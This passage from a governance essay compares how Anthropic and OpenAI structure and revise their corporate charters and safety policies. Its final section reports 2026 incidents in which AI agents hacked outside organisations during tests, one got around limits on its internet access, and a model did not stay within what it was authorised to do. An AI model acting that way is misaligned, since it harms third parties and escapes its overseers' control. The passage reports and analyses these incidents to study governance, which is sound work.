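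Outside investors would struggle to use an override in the new company, as the old threshold of 85 percent illustrates, whether or not that rule survived the listing in the same form. If the founders' special share counts, everyone else has at most 49.9 percent of the votes, so they could not reach 85 percent even together. The founders would need another 34.9 points, or about 70 percent of the remaining votes.

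In practice the founders would need less support from others, because they also own ordinary shares. Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*, a Russian report on the planned sale, says that they would keep about 22 percent of the Class A stock. That would add about 11 points of the general vote, bringing their total to roughly 61 percent. The report gives the total as 51.1 percent, which seems to be a mistake. The founders would then need only about 61 percent of the other holders' votes.

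The result is similar if the special share does not count. With 22 percent of the ordinary votes, the founders could still block an override, because the remaining 78 percent would be too few to pass one. The founders would need about four fifths of the other votes to pass an override. If the employees' stock had votes, these figures would change, but outside investors still couldn't act alone.

Google and Amazon are among the largest investors, but according to Mowshowitz they hold Class N stock, which normally has no vote unless they sell it to someone else, when it generally becomes Class A. Apart from the override, Anthropic's dependence on both companies for computing power may give them more influence than a vote would.

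The old rule requiring consent from three quarters of the directors may matter more than any stockholder threshold. Anthropic's board now has seven seats, so the rule would require six votes. The trust elects at least four directors, and at least three of them would have to agree to weaken the trust. If the rule still stands, the founders and employees could not remove the trust when all its appointees object. Mowshowitz's conclusion suggests that they can, which would make the trust considerably weaker than it was under the 2024 charter.

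The filing also allows for the Class T stock to disappear one day, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Someone who does not share the mission might also acquire the stock. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. This offers little protection, because the purpose binds directors only loosely.

Stein-Perlman had warned that the override's meaning depended on who could create votes, and the listing proved him right. Without changing the override's wording, Anthropic could have changed who held it by issuing one share.

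### Whom the trustees have to please

Fried and Reiter assume that investors have the power to override. At the listed company, investors who dislike a plan to hold back a profitable model can complain or sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders. The prospectus warns buyers of Class A stock that they cannot change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote", and that the company may make decisions against their financial interests, even in the long term.

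The founders have some of the same interests as investors. The listing left each of them with a paper fortune of more than $20 billion, according to The Irish Times, and a plan that halved the share price would cost them as much as anyone. They have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, but a founder who cares about what the charities could do with the money still has a reason to want a high share price. Investors may therefore be able to restrain the trustees through the founders.

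The founders also run the company that the trustees are supposed to watch, and the trustees would tend to yield to them, much as Lohmann's central banker yields to the government. If safety-minded founders clashed with impatient investors, the founders could protect the trust by blocking any attempt to remove it. But a mission guardian is most useful when managers are wrong about their own mission, and if the directors elected by the trustees wanted to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, he and his colleagues could lead the campaign for an override. OpenAI's board had this kind of dispute with its chief executive in 2023.

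The founders' share of the general vote also lets them elect the directors whom the trust does not. Because the trust elects a majority of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need a fully independent nominating committee. It is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, on that committee, which gives a founder a formal part in nominating directors.

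The founders won't necessarily misuse their power. They may well be more committed to safety than any large group of investors would be, and at the listing Dario Amodei promised that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure". But the structure now depends more on the founders' commitment than on the trustees'. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for a long time, with the trust taking over once enough of them leave. He thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. If the founders' and employees' special votes lapse and stockholders keep an override, Fried and Reiter's account could apply again many years from now.

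The sale is also some evidence against their prediction that investors will refuse to fund companies whose guardians they can't remove. About half of the institutional accounts that wanted shares got none, even though the prospectus said plainly how little power the shares carried. Those investors may have trusted the founders to restrain the trustees, or they may have thought Anthropic would make them a lot of money. A company with less impressive revenue might not have found buyers on these terms.

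### OpenAI and the attorneys general

A nonprofit controls OpenAI, so changes to its structure involve charity law as well as company law. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the business. It dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. On 28 October 2025, it completed a restructuring that turned the business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control.

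The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathleen Jennings and Rob Bonta, let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead on conditions. Jennings set hers out in a statement of no objection, and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. The Delaware statement also requires OpenAI to give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

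Advance notice is weaker than a right of consent. An attorney general who objects to a change can negotiate, and can ask a court to stop it if it would violate the charity's purpose, but cannot veto it. OpenAI's retreat in 2025 suggests that the prospect of a long legal fight can be nearly as effective as a veto. The company needed the restructuring to satisfy investors, so even a delay would have been expensive.

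Investors in OpenAI cannot easily initiate a change to its charter. Delaware law generally requires a company's board to propose a charter amendment before stockholders vote on it, and the foundation chooses the board. The foundation owned about 26 percent of the company after the restructuring, slightly less than Microsoft, but its right to appoint directors doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

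The foundation's independence from the company is the weak point. When the new structure began, every foundation director except Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI committed to having at least two foundation directors who were not on the company's board within a year. If nearly the same people sit on both boards, the foundation's consent adds little protection against a change that the company's directors already want, and the attorneys general have to do most of the checking.

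Stockholders may vote to weaken a mission lock because they expect the share price to rise, and they do not have to explain their votes. An attorney general who objects to a change must base the objection on the charity's purpose and may have to defend it in court. An attorney general can also demand concessions in return for allowing a change, while stockholders can usually only accept or reject what the board proposes.

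Relying on officials also has weaknesses. Voters elect the attorneys general of both states, so a successor may care less about OpenAI than Jennings or Bonta did. Their offices have many other duties and know less about AI than the company does. Jennings and Bonta also accepted the end of OpenAI's cap on investors' profits, one of its best-known promises. Whether that was a good bargain depends on how much the safety committee and the foundation's control are worth in practice, which nobody can know until one of them blocks something profitable.

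A stock-market listing would put more pressure on the arrangement. OpenAI had planned to go public in 2026, but Business Today reports that Altman said it had delayed the listing to deal with safety concerns. Selling new shares would shrink the foundation's stake without necessarily affecting its right to choose directors. If OpenAI wanted to give its managers a special share like the one Anthropic's founders hold, it would almost certainly have to notify the attorneys general first. Anthropic has no controlling charity and could seek its stockholders' approval without giving that notice.

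### The two routes compared

The routes for changing Anthropic's and OpenAI's governing documents both lead to permanent amendments. They mostly lack the features that limit abuse of treaty escape clauses, though OpenAI's route has an outside judge.

| Feature | Changing Anthropic's trust | Changing OpenAI's structure |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None: enough votes suffice, whatever the reason | None, but a significant change requires notice |
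| Proof of need | None | None by rule, though officials can ask for reasons |
| Outside judge | None before the vote, though some parties can sue | Two attorneys general, who can go to court |
| Time limit | None: a change lasts until another amendment | None: a change lasts until another amendment |
| Visibility | A listed company must disclose votes and charter changes | Officials hear first, and the public may hear later |
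| Cost | No set payment, but the share price may fall | No set payment, but officials can demand concessions |

Anthropic's listing has made its governance more visible. Stein-Perlman had to request the charter from Delaware in 2024, while anyone can now read the prospectus. Disclosure helps most if readers can act on it, and Anthropic's public stockholders have little power to do so.

Neither company imposes a cost of escape in Rosendorff and Milner's sense. A high voting threshold makes a change hard to pass, but once it passes, its supporters face no further penalty and don't have to return to the old rules. A company that only wants to release one model early doesn't need to change its governing documents, because it can rewrite its safety policy.

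## How AI companies have changed their safety policies

Companies change their safety policies far more often than their charters. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026, including five times in 2026. Nobody outside the company has to agree to a revision, so the policy's history shows what a company does when one of its own promises becomes hard to keep.

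### The original pledge

Anthropic (2023) built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels, modelled on the rules that laboratories follow for dangerous germs. Each level matched a degree of danger with a set of safeguards. Anthropic placed its models at level 2, meaning they showed only early signs of dangerous abilities. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. If a model seemed likely to reach a level before the safeguards for that level were ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay release until they were. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), still described all this as "a public commitment".

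Anthropic's board has always been able to change its safety policy without the consent of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, though it must consult the trust first. Under version 2.2, of May 2025, the chief executive and the employee responsible for the policy proposed changes, and Anthropic had to publish them before they took effect. Since version 3.0, it may publish changes on the day they take effect. The trust's appointees were not yet a majority of the board when it approved version 3.0.

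Anthropic's early revisions to its safety policy were small, but several eased a rule that the company had just failed to meet or would soon have to meet. Its log of changes records that it finished a round of safety tests three days after a three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy allowed six months (Anthropic, 2026). In 2023 it had promised to define the tests for level 4 before training a level 3 model, but it dropped that promise in March 2025. In May it applied level 3 safeguards for the first time, and that same month it narrowed the level 3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

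Anthropic gave a reason for each change: rushed tests were less reliable, dangerous abilities did not emerge in distinct levels, and the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. The March 2025 update also added some higher danger thresholds. Anthropic's reasons were sensible, but a company is not tightly bound by a rule it can amend whenever it has a sensible reason.

### What Anthropic said about careless rivals

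In 2023 Anthropic said that a rival's dangerous model would not justify making one itself, because accepting that excuse would encourage a race to the bottom. It allowed one exception, an "extreme emergency" in which someone such as a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would explain its case publicly as far as it could.

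The second version made the exception much wider. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate, but it no longer had to consult any government first.

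| Version | When others' conduct could justify weaker safeguards | What Anthropic had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | An extreme emergency, with global catastrophe imminent | Consult governments and argue its case publicly |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | A rival reaches a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and creates a serious risk | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation |
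| 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) | No trigger, because most of the stronger safeguards are now only recommendations | Get the board's and the trust's approval if the argument about rivals plays a major role |

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund call the exception in the policy's second version an escape clause. The exception had a trigger, as an escape clause should. But it was really a route for amending the policy, since Anthropic put it in a footnote to the rule on changing the policy and set no date for restoring the old safeguards.

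### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge to pause and no longer sets out escalating levels of safeguards for future models. The policy once required security strong enough to stop most governments from stealing a model at later levels. It now recommends that security for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendation alone.

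Anthropic kept its existing level 3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. It also kept a channel for employees to report violations anonymously, and a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its own procedures. It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it expressly doesn't treat as hard commitments. It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models, including some it uses only internally.

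One of the additions gives the trust more power. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because rivals' models create much of the danger anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also discuss how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to promote regulation. The approval requirement is the closest the policy comes to a deterrent against escape, since managers who want to blame the competition need the trust's consent. But the policy doesn't give the trust the decision on whether the argument about rivals played a "major role". Since April 2026 the trust can at least demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval to choose the reviewers.

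### What Appendix A still promises

Anthropic still makes some promises to delay, in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". They apply only to "highly capable" models. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research. The July revision clarified that a model doesn't qualify if it merely offsets a slowdown from other causes.

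The first promise applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The second promise applies in the opposite case, when every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that strong argument about its own. Anthropic will then delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. The third promise is broader but weaker. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

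These promises leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all close to a highly capable model, and one of the rivals is careless. Anthropic is not in the lead and its competitors are not all careful, so it has not promised to delay. The second promise is also hard to trigger, because it requires evidence about every competitor. If four rivals each had an independent 80 percent chance of convincing Anthropic that it was careful, the chance that all four would succeed would be only 41 percent.

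The starting point also matters. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and might lower them if others didn't match them, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and will raise them if others do. Two companies that both followed the old rule would start strict and stay strict, since each would see the other matching it. Under the new rule, each can wait indefinitely for the other to move first. In practice, Anthropic's rivals had not fully adopted its old rule, so the strict starting point may have achieved less than this example suggests.

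In April 2026, after readers asked about the wording, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. It called this a clarification, which is accurate because a company is free to pause whether or not its policy says so.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer stops while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In the announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) adds that the danger thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but those results were also unclear, and more powerful models are available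 by the time such studies finish.

Anthropic had expected governments to act as the dangers became clearer, but they mostly hadn't. It also doubted that any company could meet the highest security standards alone. The research institute RAND had concluded in a report that protection against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the policy's higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

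According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy but became more positive as they studied it. In their view, Anthropic had three options once it doubted that it would pause: pause anyway and fall behind, keep the pledge and use the footnote, or drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the third. They think using the footnote would have tempted Anthropic to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They still think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may weaken their policies without offering more transparency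 in return. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and they argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation.

### The charge of a broken promise

Most of the harshest critics don't argue that Anthropic should have kept the pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it wouldn't keep the pledge, but says it broke promises that other people had relied on. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, calls the old policy unworkable and says Anthropic should never have published it. He also says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were vague, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic could not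 have read the policy.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, alleges that Anthropic gained from this impression. He thinks the company used the pledge to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. If he is right, Anthropic got much of the benefit in advance, and the people who provided it could not take it back.

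Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, gives the main defence of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. Drake Thomas, another employee, supports the new version but thinks that the wording of the first version and the way staff talked about it made the commitments sound much firmer than they were, and that this showed poor judgement. He also says that many employees could follow discussions of something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, more than a year before the public heard of it.

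Karnofsky is right about the rules, since the board followed the procedure for changing the policy. But the critics describe more accurately what a reader in 2023 would have understood. That year, Anthropic wrote that it expected most changes to be incremental, and it mentioned substantial loosening only for an extreme emergency. The 2024 footnote gave fair warning that this had changed, although few people would have relied on a footnote when planning their careers.

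### Was it an escape or an amendment?

Anthropic dropped the pledge by amending its policy. The footnote contained a triggering condition, but Anthropic did not claim that any rival had met it. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop and careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". No outside judge examined its reasons. Anthropic set no date for the pledge to return, and revised the policy four more times by July without restoring it.

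Anthropic faced no penalty except criticism. That may have made some researchers less willing to work there or to trust its next promise, a real loss but hard to measure. Investors don't seem to have been worried, and they rushed to buy the company's shares nine months later.

Anthropic could also have written a proper escape clause, a fourth option that Williams and Freund don't discuss. It could have kept the pledge but allowed itself to suspend it for, say, six months if the trust agreed that a named rival had met the trigger. Anthropic would have had to publish the evidence, and the pledge would have applied again afterward.

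Rosendorff and Milner's model gives only limited support to suspending the pledge instead of amending it, because the model deals with temporary difficulties. Anthropic's reasons for the change were strong competition, unhelpful politics and security standards that no company can meet, and none of these was likely to go away in six months. If it was right about them, it would have had to renew the suspension repeatedly, and an open amendment was more honest. Still, a suspension would have required Anthropic to justify itself at every renewal, whereas critics now have to persuade it to restore the pledge.

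### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a comparable clause. The April 2025 version allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

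OpenAI's clause is better drafted than Anthropic's footnote. OpenAI has to confirm what a rival has done, while Anthropic could have acted because a rival was about to cross a threshold. The announcement makes each use visible, and the last condition sets a minimum level of safeguards. That minimum may be very low. If safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI were at 8 when a rival released a dangerous system with safeguards of 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the rival. Only OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk would keep its safeguards above that level.

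The clause also has no time limit and no outside judge. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions, and it does not have to restore its safeguards if the rival improves.

OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause, and using it would have required a public announcement. As with the override in Lohmann's model, the clause may have had an influence without being used, since employees who know that a requirement can be lowered may argue for it less firmly. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules, so the clause may not last in its 2025 form.

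### Does having to give reasons deter changes?

A California law known as SB 53 has regulated such changes since January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

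Governments that use the trade exceptions Pelc favours must also justify themselves, but a trading partner can challenge the justification before a panel, which can reject it. Under SB 53 a developer has to publish its reasons, but they don't have to convince anyone. A company could probably comply by writing that its competitors were moving faster. The maximum penalty is also tiny for these companies, at about a thousandth of one percent of what Anthropic raised in its listing.

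Having to publish a justification is therefore a very weak deterrent to using the escape clause. The law may do more good by making secret breaches risky. A developer that finds a rule inconvenient has to keep it or change it openly, so employees, journalists and legislators at least learn of any change. The law could also encourage vaguer promises if companies risk a penalty for breaking a precise rule but not for missing an aspiration.

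SB 53 may not have applied to the pause pledge. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If the pledge was never part of the compliance framework, Anthropic may not have had to justify dropping it. The company still published a long justification on the day the change took effect. Critics found much to dispute in it, but their objections did not bring the pledge back.

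### The pauses of 2026

A few months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, both companies paused some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models after an agent in training had got around limits on its internet access. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

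Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August it announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

These pauses are evidence against the most cynical view, that a company without a binding pledge will never stop for safety. They are also consistent with what Anthropic wrote in April about pausing in cases its appendix doesn't cover. Most governments showed similar restraint over tariffs after 2008.

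But Anthropic's old pledge was to stop before a model could do serious harm, if its safeguards weren't ready. In the summer of 2026 the companies mostly stopped after their models had already attacked somebody. By then a company has strong selfish reasons to stop, because it may face lawsuits, investigations and angry customers. It would have fewer such reasons if a model had passed a worrying test but harmed nobody.

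The pauses were also short or partial, at least at first, and both companies were dealing with similar incidents at about the same time, so neither had to slow down while its main rival carried on as normal. Anthropic had dropped the pledge because of that kind of competition. Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. Pausing some of its riskier training for several weeks probably doesn't meet that condition.

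The pauses also don't show that the pledge was unnecessary, because nobody knows whether Anthropic would have stopped sooner, or for longer, if the pledge had still been in force. OpenAI can't serve as a comparison because its policy and its incident were both different.

The shelved release is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up expected revenue because of internal tests, before the public had used the model. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product that business customers might not have wanted. A harder test would be deciding whether to release a model that works as intended and that customers want, but that could help a stranger build a weapon, when a rival is already selling something similar.
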